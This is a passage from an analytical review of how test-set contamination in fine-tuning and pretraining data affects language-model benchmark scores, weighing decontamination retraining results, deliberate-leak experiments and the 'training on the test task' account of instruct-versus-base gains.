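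A real leak would probably add less than the maximum, because the training response may be wrong or may not be the kind of answer the test requires. For example, the solutions in NuminaMath-TIR (tool-integrated reasoning) use program code, while Lambert and colleagues ask for written reasoning on MATH.

Models also see each SFT example only a few times (twice for Tülu 3). In one of Spiesberger's experiments with Olmo-3-7B, training on reworded test items raised accuracy on those items by a statistically insignificant 1.8 points in the shorter run, but by 16.9 points in the longer one. But the argument from few repetitions is weaker for Evol CodeAlpaca, because a model that goes through it twice sees dozens of variants of the same leaked problem.

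### What happened to the scores

Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each intermediate version of their SFT mixture. The first three versions added datasets to improve performance. The fourth and fifth came from several rounds of decontamination, which caused "small drops in performance".

Whether a small drop is real depends on the seed noise, which the team measured on the final SFT mixture:

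| Model size | Average scores with different seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 59.8, 59.8, 59.8, 59.9, 60.1 | 0.13 |
| 70 billion parameters | 70.0, 71.8, 72.6 | 1.3 |

The difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 0.18 points for the 8B model and 1.9 points for the 70B model. Seed noise could therefore easily produce a half-point drop in the average at 70B, but such a drop would be hard to explain as noise at 8B. The decontamination result is for the 8B model, so the small drops may well be real.

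Even a real drop in score may not come entirely from removing leaks. Lambert and colleagues also trained on smaller samples of the final mixture, and the average score kept improving as they added data, up to the full mixture. Removing any examples, leaked or not, could therefore lower the score. If so, the effect of the leaks was even smaller than the drop they saw.

The twelve-benchmark average could still hide a larger drop on one or two benchmarks, such as HumanEval and HumanEval+.

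How the team chose its final models also makes small score drops from filtering harder to notice. They kept the best seed at each size, which was 0.2 points above the mean for the 8B model and 1.1 points above it for the 70B model. For the 70B model, picking the best seed could offset a one-point drop from filtering.

### Why Tülu 3 is not a clean test

The intermediate mixtures differ in more than filtering. During development, the team also added and removed datasets to improve weak skills and took smaller samples of very large ones. Decontamination was the main change in versions 4 and 5, but other changes may also have raised or lowered the scores. The team reports no control run with data removed at random, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from removing leaked test data and how much from having less training data.

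More seriously, the team used benchmark scores to decide how much to remove. When dropping a contaminated dataset would have significantly hurt performance, they kept it and deleted only the matching examples. This is a sensible way to build a good model, but it also makes decontamination appear to have little effect on scores, because the team avoided the removals that would have lowered them significantly.

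A dataset might contain 100 recognizable copies of test questions and 1,000 reworded ones that the filter can't detect. Dropping the dataset would lower the scores a lot, so under the rule the team keeps it and deletes only the 100 copies. The scores then barely change, mainly because most of the leaked questions are still in the data.

The best evidence for this view would therefore be a controlled comparison of the same base model fine-tuned on the original data and on the cleaned data. Such comparisons are rare for large general mixtures like Tülu 3's, but some exist for coding data, including the most contaminated dataset in the Tülu 3 table.

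### The same coding dataset with and without the leak

Lambert and colleagues checked a version of Evol CodeAlpaca that was already partly clean. The team behind *Magicoder* (2023), a family of coding models, had removed 89 problems that exactly matched problems in one of four benchmarks, including HumanEval. The 70.7% overlap remained after this removal. *WaveCoder* (2023) also reports serious HumanEval leakage in the same dataset, found by comparing embeddings of the code.

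*How Do Your Code LLMs Perform?* (2024) gives scores for models trained on this dataset before and after a further round of cleaning. The cleaning shrank the dataset by 2.8%, from 111,183 to 108,063 examples.

| Benchmark | Original dataset | Cleaned dataset | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 68.3 | 65.9 | −2.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 64.0 | 59.8 | −4.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 15.3 | 13.0 | −2.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy problems | 38.7 | 34.5 | −4.2 |

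The score dropped by four problems out of 164 on HumanEval and by seven on HumanEval+. The model had one attempt at each problem, so a leak had much more room to raise the score than in the Tülu 3 tests. With 70.7% of the problems leaked and a clean accuracy of 65.9%, a leak could have raised the score by at most 0.707 × (1 − 0.659) = 0.241, or 24.1 points. The observed drop on HumanEval was 2.4 points, about a tenth of that limit.

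The LiveCodeBench results suggest that memorization doesn't explain even this small drop. LiveCodeBench consists of problems from recent programming contests, while the paper measured leakage against HumanEval. Deleting copies of HumanEval problems shouldn't affect memorization of contest problems, yet the LiveCodeBench score fell by almost as much as the HumanEval score. The deleted examples may have been useful for learning to code in general, or both drops may have been mostly noise. A random-removal control would help distinguish between these explanations.

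The paper also cleaned a second dataset, Codefuse-Evol-Instruct, which shrank by only 0.7%. The HumanEval score fell from 61.0 to 59.1, a difference of three problems, and HumanEval+ stayed at 53.7. LiveCodeBench fell by about a point here too.

These results are good evidence that a leak can cover most of a benchmark without producing most of the score. But they don't measure the effect of exact copies, which were already gone from the first dataset, and the cleaning may have missed some of the reworded ones. The filter removed 3,120 examples, about 800 fewer than Lambert and colleagues deleted from the same dataset.

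### Removing everything similar to the test

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, went further and deleted training examples that resembled test problems without copying them. Their model, phi-1, has 1.3 billion parameters and writes Python code. Fine-tuning the base version on 879,500 short exercises generated by GPT-3.5 raised its HumanEval score from 29% to 50.6%.

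The researchers first searched for runs of 13 words that the exercises shared with HumanEval. Four test problems had a match, and all four were false positives. In one, the exercise and the test problem defined the frequency of an integer in the same words but were different tasks.

They then measured similarity in two other ways, by comparing embeddings of the code and by comparing program structure while ignoring variable names and comments. They kept the embedding threshold fixed and lowered the structural one in steps from 0.95 to 0.80, so that looser matches also counted as similar. The strictest setting removed 42,500 exercises and the loosest removed 354,000, or 40% of the data. They retrained the model at each setting.

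The table gives their results and the leakage estimates from the split test in the previous section. The estimates are calculated from the scores Gunasekar and colleagues report for similar and non-similar problems.

| Structural match threshold | Test problems with a similar exercise | HumanEval after retraining | Surviving gain over base | Split-test estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 of 164 | 50.6 | 21.6 | 5.4 |
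| 0.90 | 93 of 164 | 45.1 | 16.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.85 | 106 of 164 | 46.3 | 17.3 | 9.4 |
| 0.80 | 116 of 164 | 45.1 | 16.1 | 3.4 |

At its lowest score, the retrained model kept 16.1 of the 21.6 points gained, or about three quarters. It still beat StarCoder, which has more than ten times as many parameters and scored 41.5%. Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination, even loosely defined, does not explain the improvement.

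This seems right for most of the improvement, though the split test shows why the overall score isn't enough. In the first row, filtering seems to cost nothing. But the retrained model got five fewer of the 71 similar problems right and five more of the other 93. Those changes cancel in the total. If the similar problems would otherwise have improved as much as the rest, the removed exercises had been adding:

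71/164 × (5/71 + 5/93) = 0.054, or 5.4 points

The estimates are very noisy. They go up and then down as the filter gets stricter, and each one depends on a few problems. Taken at face value, they range from about a sixth to a little under half of the gain from fine-tuning.

The drop in score also probably overstates the effect of contamination. The 13-word search found no exercises copied from HumanEval, and some of the exercises that the researchers removed were only vaguely similar to its problems. An exercise about sorting a list can help a model solve a different problem about sorting a list, and the pruning removes this legitimate practice along with any disguised copies. The researchers also did not run a control that removed exercises at random, and losing 40% of the exercises could lower the score whatever they contained.

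The phi-1 results also show that a comparison without retraining can mislead. At the strictest setting, the original model solved 81.7% of the similar problems and 26.9% of the others. The similar problems were mostly easier. The retrained model still solved 74.6% of them, and StarCoder also did about twice as well on them as on the rest. Without retraining, someone who trusted only the non-overlapping problems might conclude that similarity had inflated the overall score of 50.6% by 23.7 points, which is more than fine-tuning added in total.

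Gunasekar and colleagues also had a team that hadn't seen the training exercises write 50 unusual new problems. GPT-4 graded the solutions, giving credit for partly correct logic. The base model scored 37% and phi-1 scored 52%, a gain of 15 points on problems that couldn't have leaked. This isn't directly comparable with the 21.6-point gain on HumanEval because the grading differs, but it is further evidence that fine-tuning taught the model something useful or at least brought it out.

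### What other open recipes add

Published recipes often describe how their filters work and how much material the filters removed. These details are less informative than a retrained model, but they help estimate the downside of filtering.

A mixture may contain very few recognizable test items. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an SFT mixture of 9.01 million examples. An 8-word search followed by manual review confirmed test material in 58 of them, or about one in 155,000. Removing them would not noticeably reduce the amount of training data.

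A tiny number of leaked examples can still matter for a small benchmark. Most of the matches in Rufus-Air were problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school maths competition with 30 problems a year. Each leaked problem that a model would otherwise get wrong can add more than 3 points to its score.

Filters may also delete uncontaminated examples. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes open training data for reasoning models, measured how often this happens on a test collection of 3,092 contaminated and 3,000 uncontaminated questions. A filter tuned to catch nearly all of the contaminated questions wrongly removed only 1.4% of the uncontaminated ones. If a filter performs this well on a real training mixture, decontamination should rarely remove much useful data.

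*Olmo 3* (2025) shows that a filter can also fail without anyone noticing at first. Because of a preprocessing mistake, the first version of its decontamination tool did not remove questions from SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension benchmark. It also mishandled DROP, where each item combines a long passage with a short question. Anyone who had retrained on the resulting data would have seen no drop on SQuAD v2 and might have concluded that the leak was harmless. Before interpreting a small drop, an experimenter should check that the filter removed the test items, for example by planting known copies before filtering and searching for them afterwards.

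### Overlap in pretraining data

Researchers have also run matched comparisons on pretraining data. These show whether test questions in a large training set necessarily raise scores, but they can't show how leaks affect the difference between instruct and base scores.

*DataComp-LM* (2024) presents a large open pretraining dataset, and its team checked whether test questions on web pages explained the dataset's good results. They searched for pages containing an MMLU or HellaSwag question and at least one of its answer options. For MMLU, they matched only the last sentence of each question so that formatting differences would hide fewer matches. They then deleted the matching text and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest.

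The original model scored 51.8% on MMLU and 77.9% on HellaSwag, and the retrained model did no worse on either. The team concluded that leaked test questions were unlikely to explain the dataset's advantage on these benchmarks.

The search in this experiment was deliberately broad and produced many false positives, so it should have removed most of the plainly copied questions. The team deleted only the matching strings and kept the rest of each page, so the model lost very little other text. That makes a random-removal control less important.

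*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) had more mixed results. The paper introduced a method for selecting good documents from web data and compared it with an ordinary web dataset, training models on both with and without decontamination. Decontamination removed every document that shared a 13-word run with a benchmark. In English, it slightly lowered scores for both datasets, but models trained on the selected, decontaminated documents still did better than models trained on the ordinary data without decontamination.

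In French, decontamination barely changed the results of models trained on selected documents and improved results for the ordinary dataset. Removing test questions shouldn't make a model better at a test, so the improvement probably comes from noise or from the loss of some low-quality documents. Either could also produce a small drop, so the slight decrease in English may not be due to the removal of leaked test questions.

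These results support the view that filtering lowers scores only slightly, but they don't settle whether the same is true for fine-tuning. In pretraining, a test question is a tiny part of a huge amount of text, and the model may see it long before training ends. Fine-tuning comes last, uses far less data and usually presents the question in the same form as the test, with an answer attached. *Olmo 3* concentrated its decontamination on a late phase of pretraining for a similar reason, citing evidence that models memorize most strongly near the end of training.

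## The case that leaked test items inflate scores substantially

A small drop after filtering can also mean that the filter missed most of the leaks. Several teams have avoided this problem by adding test items to data they believe to be clean, then comparing the resulting model with one trained only on clean data. The contaminated models often score about 10 points higher, and sometimes much more.

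### A leak compared with more honest data

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of problems with step-by-step solutions. The first contained 15,000 clean examples from OpenThoughts3, an open collection of reasoning data. The second contained 10,000 clean examples and three copies of every question in six maths and science benchmarks, for a total of 13,735. The third contained all 1.2 million examples in OpenThoughts3.

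Most of these benchmarks lack worked solutions, so the team had a stronger model, QwQ-32B, attempt each question 64 times. They kept a correct solution if there was one and a wrong one otherwise.

| Benchmark | 15,000 clean | 10,000 clean plus benchmarks | 1.2 million clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench (competition maths) | 50.8 | 58.5 | 63.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 41.7 | 59.1 | 50.9 |
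| AIME 2025 | 21.7 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 62.5 |
| Minerva Math (quantitative reasoning) | 34.0 | 44.5 | 37.5 |
| AMC 2023 (high-school maths) | 77.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 |
| Average | 42.47 | 53.27 | 61.18 |

(The last two GPQA scores are worked out from the averages.)

The leak added 10.8 points to the average, and this may be an underestimate because the contaminated model trained on fewer examples than the first clean one. In another of the team's experiments, a model trained on 10,000 clean examples alone averaged 38.4, which is 14.9 points below the contaminated model. A model trained on 13,735 clean examples, as many as the contaminated model had, would probably score between the two clean models, so the leak's effect is probably between 10.8 and 14.9 points.

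Training on 1.2 million clean examples instead of 15,000 raised the average score by 18.7 points, more than the leak did, so a high score doesn't prove contamination. But this took 80 times as much data, while a few thousand leaked examples produced a gain more than half as large. The contaminated model beat the one trained on 1.2 million examples by 8 points on GPQA and 7 on Minerva Math, so anyone comparing the two on those benchmarks alone would pick the wrong model.

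The leak also raised scores far less than full memorization would have. QwQ-32B solved 93% of the AIME problems, and the contaminated model trained on each solution about 15 times (three copies, with the team's default of five passes through the data), but it got only 40% of the problems right. Its AMC 2023 score did not improve, although QwQ-32B had solved all 40 problems. Long chains of reasoning seem to be hard to memorize well enough to reproduce the answer.

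### Splitting the gain from further training

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues leaked only half of each benchmark's questions. They also tested the model before any of this fine-tuning, so it's possible to split the total gain into a surviving part and a leaked part:

| Starting model | Before | Clean data | Clean data plus leak | Surviving gain | Effect of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
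| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.2 | 38.4 | 47.2 | 11.2 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.7 | 33.3 | 40.7 | 18.6 | 7.4 |

Leakage therefore accounts for 44% of the gain on Qwen and 29% on Llama. Some of that share may instead come from the extra examples, since the contaminated sets were about 19% larger than the clean ones. Both starting models had already been post-trained, so these gains come from further fine-tuning and are not the full difference between instruct and base models.

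Later training on clean data did not fully remove the inflation. The contaminated Qwen model's average stayed at about 47.5 after four more passes through clean SFT data. After a short stage of reinforcement learning on clean problems, it scored 45.6, while a model trained only on clean data scored 40.5 after the same stage, so about 5 points of inflation remained.

A leak in the reinforcement-learning stage had much less effect. When the team added the benchmark questions there and kept the SFT data clean, Qwen scored 39.7, slightly below the 40.5 it reached without them. Llama scored 2 points higher with the leak. The effect may be small because the model never sees a worked solution during reinforcement learning. But the stage was short, and a longer one might let the model learn more of the answers.

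### Equal numbers of examples

Chai and colleagues trained their clean and contaminated models on the same number of examples. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 as well as Mistral, all fine-tuned on the general instruction dataset OpenOrca. The table shows the accuracy of the clean model, then that of the contaminated model whose training data included each leaked item three times.

| Benchmark and model | Leaked items | Same items, reworded | Other items |
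|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Mistral | 28.7 → 97.6 | 24.9 → 97.1 | 26.9 → 86.1 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 | 55.5 → 97.6 | 53.1 → 95.2 | 57.2 → 88.5 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3 | 47.4 → 98.6 | 46.7 → 98.1 | 45.2 → 92.8 |
| MMLU, Mistral | 45.1 → 89.2 | 43.4 → 87.5 | 40.6 → 47.5 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 | 67.0 → 90.5 | 67.1 → 87.2 | 67.3 → 74.4 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 | 57.6 → 92.1 | 56.5 → 90.1 | 54.9 → 66.9 |

On TruthfulQA, the three clean models scored up to 27 points apart. After the leak, they scored within a point of each other on the leaked items, and a leak of this kind makes the benchmark useless for comparing them.

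The contaminated models lost at most about 3 points when the questions were reworded, so they had not simply memorized the exact text. All three models' scores on other items also rose, by much more on TruthfulQA (31 to 59 points) than on MMLU (7 to 12). A likely reason is that the tempting answer in TruthfulQA items is typically a popular misconception, while a leaked MMLU question about law doesn't help much with one about chemistry.

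A partial leak would raise the published score much less. If 10% of MMLU had leaked and Llama 3 had gained 34.5 points on those items and nothing on the rest, its overall score would have risen by about 3.5 points.

### Reworded test questions in a real training set

Developers usually filter exact copies of test items out of their training data, so any test material left is more likely to be reworded. Spiesberger searched for such material in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data.

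The researchers call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This covers more than paraphrases. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, asks for a function that checks whether two lists share an element. A training example that asks for all the shared elements counts as a duplicate, because anyone who can list them can also tell whether there are any.

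For each test item, the researchers used embeddings to find the training texts closest in meaning, and a language model judged up to 100 of them from each dataset. Every MBPP task had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The researchers found none for the murder mysteries in MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, they found few reworded items but exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set, all in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed that mistake.

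Finding at least one duplicate among hundreds of candidates is easy. On MBPP pairs that the researchers had labeled by hand as unrelated, the judge wrongly reported a duplicate about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would almost always report at least one false duplicate among 100 unrelated pairs. The researchers had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs to reduce these errors. For MBPP, the closest match alone was a duplicate for about 90% of tasks, so false alarms can't explain most of the result.

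A better objection is that many of these duplicates are ordinary programming exercises. One MBPP task is to remove the odd numbers from a list, and its duplicate asks for the even ones. Among the MBPP duplicates that the researchers sorted by type, 43% had a different problem statement and shared only the algorithm, while 2% were nearly word-for-word copies. The 100% figure may therefore reflect how common MBPP's tasks are more than any leak of the benchmark.

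### What "shallow" generalization means

To measure how leaked test items affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on exact or reworded versions of one half, with step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark.

For MuSR, the researchers could control how much each question changed. Its mysteries come from logical trees of facts about two suspects. In the mildest version, they generated a new story from the same tree. In the strongest version, which appears in the table, they also changed the facts about the innocent suspect but kept the same solution.

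| Training data | Before (all items) | Trained-on half | Held-out half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, reworded | 66.0 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 28.3 → 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
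| MBPP, reworded | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

The researchers call generalization shallow when training on some of a benchmark's items improves the score on its other items but not on related benchmarks. Such a model has learned more than a list of answers, but little that is useful outside the test. The benchmark score then overstates how much the model has improved.

This pattern is clearest on MuSR. Accuracy rose by more than 20 points on both halves, while the score on True Detective, another set of mysteries, stayed the same. However, Olmo 3 scored close to chance on True Detective throughout, so that test might not have shown a real improvement. For ZebraLogic, the related benchmark was ARC-Challenge, which consists of science questions that aren't very similar to logic puzzles. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

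The MBPP result doesn't fit the definition. Training on reworded MBPP tasks raised the HumanEval score by 11.7 points, more than it raised the score on MBPP's held-out half. That looks like a broader improvement in writing short Python functions.

It's also unclear how much of the MuSR gain came from the duplicates themselves. The comparison model had no extra fine-tuning, while the others learned from solutions by a much stronger model. With a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, the fine-tuned models reached about 82% instead of 86% or 87%, so the quality of the solutions mattered. No model was trained on new mysteries with unrelated logical trees, which would show whether any well-solved mystery helps as much as a duplicate of a test item. Training on merely similar texts produced no gain, but none of those texts were mysteries of this kind, so that result doesn't answer the question.

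### A leak at an estimated natural rate

Spiesberger also tried to make the leak realistic. Of the 0.1% of texts closest to an MBPP task, about 40% were duplicates of it. This gives an estimated rate of 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or four duplicates of each task per 10,000 training examples.

The researchers applied this rate to MuSR because the Olmo 3 post-training data had no MuSR duplicates of its own. They started from three base models and trained each on three versions of a set of 10,000 examples:

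- The clean version had 10,000 decontaminated examples from Olmo 3's SFT data.
- In the contaminated version, 500 of those examples made way for four reworded versions of each of 125 MuSR questions.
- In the exact version, four plain copies of each question took the same 500 places.

They tested every model after each epoch (one full pass through the training data) and sampled 20 answers to each question. The table gives the results after 5 and 10 epochs, with trained-on items first and held-out items second.

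| Model | Epochs | Clean | Reworded leak | Exact leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 5 | 56.3 / 57.4 | 58.1 / 56.5 | 71.1 / 55.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 10 | 52.5 / 51.0 | 69.4 / 62.4 | 75.5 / 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 59.5 / 53.8 | 59.4 / 59.0 | 71.9 / 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 60.4 / 59.0 | 73.6 / 68.9 | 99.2 / 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5 | 55.4 / 56.4 | 70.4 / 69.0 | 99.5 / 73.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10 | 62.3 / 63.3 | 77.6 / 74.7 | 100.0 / 75.0 |

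After 10 epochs, the reworded leak raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points on the trained-on items and by 10 to 11 points on the held-out ones. All these differences are statistically significant, although the tests account only for the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs.

This experiment comes closest to the question of how much of an instruct-minus-base difference a leak can explain, because it starts from base models and the clean and contaminated sets are the same size. Averaging the two halves gives the following split for the reworded leak:

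| Model | Base score | Surviving gain, 5 epochs | Effect of the leak, 5 epochs | Surviving gain, 10 epochs | Effect of the leak, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.9 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.3 | 0.6 | 13.8 | 7.5 | 13.4 |

After 10 epochs, the leak accounts for 64% of the gain over the base model for both Qwen models and 88% for Olmo. This is the strongest evidence that contamination can produce most of the score difference between a fine-tuned model and its base.

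The Olmo figure may overstate the inflation. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50%. The clean Olmo model scored above that after 5 epochs and then fell back almost to 50%, perhaps because it was overtrained. A developer would have kept the 5-epoch version. Against that version, the contaminated model's lead after 10 epochs shrinks from 14.2 points to 9.1, and its lead on the held-out items shrinks from 11.4 to 5.0.

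### How the dose affects the score

The size of a leak depends on how many copies of each item the training data contains, what share of the training examples those copies make up, and how many times the model trains on them. The experiments with reasoning problems differ in all three.

| Experiment | Copies per item | Share of examples | Epochs | Times the model sees each item | Effect on the average score |
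|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, half of the items leaked | 3 | 15.7% | 5 | 15 | 8.8 |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, half of the items leaked | 9 | 15.7% | 5 | 45 | 7.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, all items leaked | 3 | 27.2% | 5 | 15 | 10.8 |
| Spiesberger, Olmo-3-7B, half of the items reworded | 4 | 5% | 5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Spiesberger, Olmo-3-7B, half of the items reworded | 4 | 5% | 10 | 40 | 14.2 |

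The size of the inflation evidently depends as much on the model as on how many times it is trained on the leaked items. Doubling the epochs raised Olmo's gain from almost nothing to 14 points, but made no real difference to Qwen3.5-9B, which had already gained about 14 points after 5 epochs. Llama was trained on each leaked item three times as often as Qwen2.5-7B and gained slightly less.

The form of the answer probably matters too. Chai and colleagues found that leaking only three copies of each item raised scores on those items by 24 to 69 points, and the gains grew as the number of copies rose from one to five. Their items were multiple-choice questions, so the model had little to remember beyond the correct option. In the reasoning experiments, the model has to learn a long solution, and the final answer is a small part of it.

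Mixing leaked test items with ordinary data can reduce how much they inflate scores. When Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model already good at reasoning, on leaked items alone, its score rose from 48.4 to 60.1. When they mixed in clean examples, it rose only to 55.3, a gain of 6.9 points instead of 11.8. The team reports that some strong models gained little from the mixed data, so it used leaked items alone in its main analysis of models already good at reasoning. That is a reasonable choice for studying deliberate cheating, but it means the gains in that analysis come from a setting chosen because the inflation was large.

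### From deliberate leaks to accidental ones

These results show that leaks can inflate scores a lot, but an honest developer wouldn't put three copies of six benchmarks into a small training set. Wang and colleagues are mainly concerned with developers who might cheat, so their results don't need to reflect accidental leaks. The main evidence that accidental leaks matter just as much is Spiesberger's natural-rate experiment.

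Only the duplicate rate in that experiment is natural. The rate, four per 10,000 examples, comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks are unusually easy to duplicate. If it held for each of the 257 tasks in the test set and no training example duplicated more than one task, about 10% of the training data would be MBPP duplicates. Because this seems too high for a general mixture, many examples must count as duplicates of several tasks. The researchers then applied the rate to a benchmark with no known duplicates in the data and trained for up to 10 epochs, while Tülu 3 used two.

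In another respect, the dose may be too small. At the same rate, the roughly 2 million prompts in Olmo 3's SFT data would contain 800 duplicates of each item instead of four. A real leak could therefore be stronger or weaker than the simulated one, depending on whether the share of leaked examples or their absolute number matters more. None of these experiments varies one while holding the other fixed.

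Real accidental leaks have shown smaller effects so far. Olmo 3 Instruct scored 28.4% on ZebraLogic before the reinforcement-learning stage that contained the exact copies, and 32.9% after it. With about half of the test set in the data, the leak could have raised the score by at most 0.495 × (1 − 0.284) = 0.354, or 35.4 points, but the score rose by 4.5. Spiesberger attributes this rise to the leak, but the previous stage had raised the score by 10.4 points without any known duplicates, so some of it could be ordinary progress. The small rise also fits the finding by Wang and colleagues that leaks inflate scores less in reinforcement learning than in SFT. In the closest real case for SFT, the cleaning of Evol CodeAlpaca, the HumanEval score also dropped by far less than the maximum.

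Spiesberger answers the charge of exaggeration by arguing that closed models may have trained on more duplicates than the search found, since developers now often create reworded training data on a large scale and Olmo 3's pretraining data contains relatively little of it. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The researchers' conclusion is also more modest than the largest numbers suggest. They hold that benchmark gains are partly shallow but not illusory, and they warn against reading the results as debunking what language models can do.

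The effect of accidental leaks probably varies widely between benchmarks. MBPP, whose exercises are common, is at one extreme. For CodeForces, the search found only a few duplicates per problem among about 350 million texts, a dose far below any these experiments tested.

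## The case that practice on the task explains the gain

Suppose a developer adds 100,000 multiple-choice questions to a fine-tuning mixture, and none of them come from MMLU. A perfect filter for MMLU questions would remove nothing, so retraining on the filtered data would produce the same model. If fine-tuning raises the MMLU score by 10 points, all 10 remain after decontamination. The whole gain may still come from practice at choosing between four lettered options, with no increase in knowledge.

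In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task", meaning any training practice that draws on knowledge of how people will evaluate the model. For example, some developers put instruction data or question-and-answer templates into pretraining, and others choose pretraining data by how much it improves benchmark scores. Unlike training on test items, this isn't cheating, and the researchers consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. But if it is the main reason instruct models outscore their base models, better filters for test items won't explain much of the difference.

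### Newer and older base models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models from before and after November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices around then.

Newer models might score higher just because developers spent more compute on them, so the researchers fitted a regression:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise

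A is the model's accuracy and r is the accuracy from guessing. C is the pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Models whose log C is below c do no better than guessing, and above c, accuracy rises with log C at rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

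The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Newer models improved little, while older models, some of which had started at chance, improved a lot. Choosing the learning rates to favor the newer models didn't restore their lead.

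The adjustment worked less well on some harder benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro the lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, and on the hardest MATH problems from 1.6 to 1.3. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the extra training questions had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the lead fell from 4.9 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant, so some of what the models learned seems specific to four-option questions. For MATH, the researchers suggest that their training problems contained too little equation formatting.

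### The same questions in a different form

Leaked test questions could also have given newer models their lead. To check this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on ARC and HellaSwag in two formats. In the usual "cloze" format, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options side by side, and counts the most probable answer as its choice. Newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark in this format. When the researchers rewrote the same questions with four lettered options, as in MMLU, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU.

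When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on MMLU in the cloze format, the newer models' lead almost disappeared. They conclude that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple-choice questions, and not necessarily because they know more.

This is good evidence against leaks as the main cause. A model that had memorized the answers should do better in both formats. It could have memorized only the letters, but it's hard to see why that would produce leads of similar size on three different benchmarks.

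Results on two newer benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, support the same conclusion. The maintainers of a public leaderboard chose them partly because they thought models were unlikely to have trained on the questions, since GPQA's creators restrict access to its test set and MuSR was new. Newer models still led by about 1.5 points on each, but after equal training the difference was at most 0.2 points.

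There is no comparable format test for GSM8K, where the lead was largest. The 600,000 maths problems may have taught the older models both how to do maths and how to lay out an answer.

### What this means for an instruct model and its base

One check by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues comes close to measuring the score difference between instruct and base models, though they did not set out to explain it. After one pass of fine-tuning on the same task data, copies of the older base models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the originals. A developer who reported gains this large for an instruct model would probably consider them a success.

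The prompts in these tests included five worked examples, which showed the original models what an answer should look like. Evidently, these helped much less than training on thousands of examples.

When the researchers gave both groups further training on the task, the difference fell to 0.6 points. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups ended up training on the same material and should have converged even if it had taught them real mathematics. Equal training can show that a lead came from something the task data provides, but not that the lead was superficial.

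The researchers also tested 36 instruct and chat models. Newer ones led older ones by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K, less than the gaps between base models, and equal training closed these gaps too. The researchers suggest that the gaps were smaller because instruction data usually contains some benchmark data, which would have helped the older models catch up. If so, the size of an instruct model's gain depends partly on how its base model was pretrained, because a base model that was already trained on multiple-choice questions has less to gain from more training on them.

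The same adjustment could extend the retraining comparison. Let B\* be the base model after some task-specific training, and F\* the filtered model after the same training. The surviving gain then splits in two:

S(F) − S(B) = [(S(F) − S(B)) − (S(F\*) − S(B\*))] + [S(F\*) − S(B\*)]

The first bracket is the part of the gain that equal practice removes, and the second is the part that remains. In the invented example, B scored 40 and F scored 54. Suppose practice raises these scores to 55 and 58. The gap shrinks from 14 points to 3, so the base model could have gained the other 11 from practice alone.

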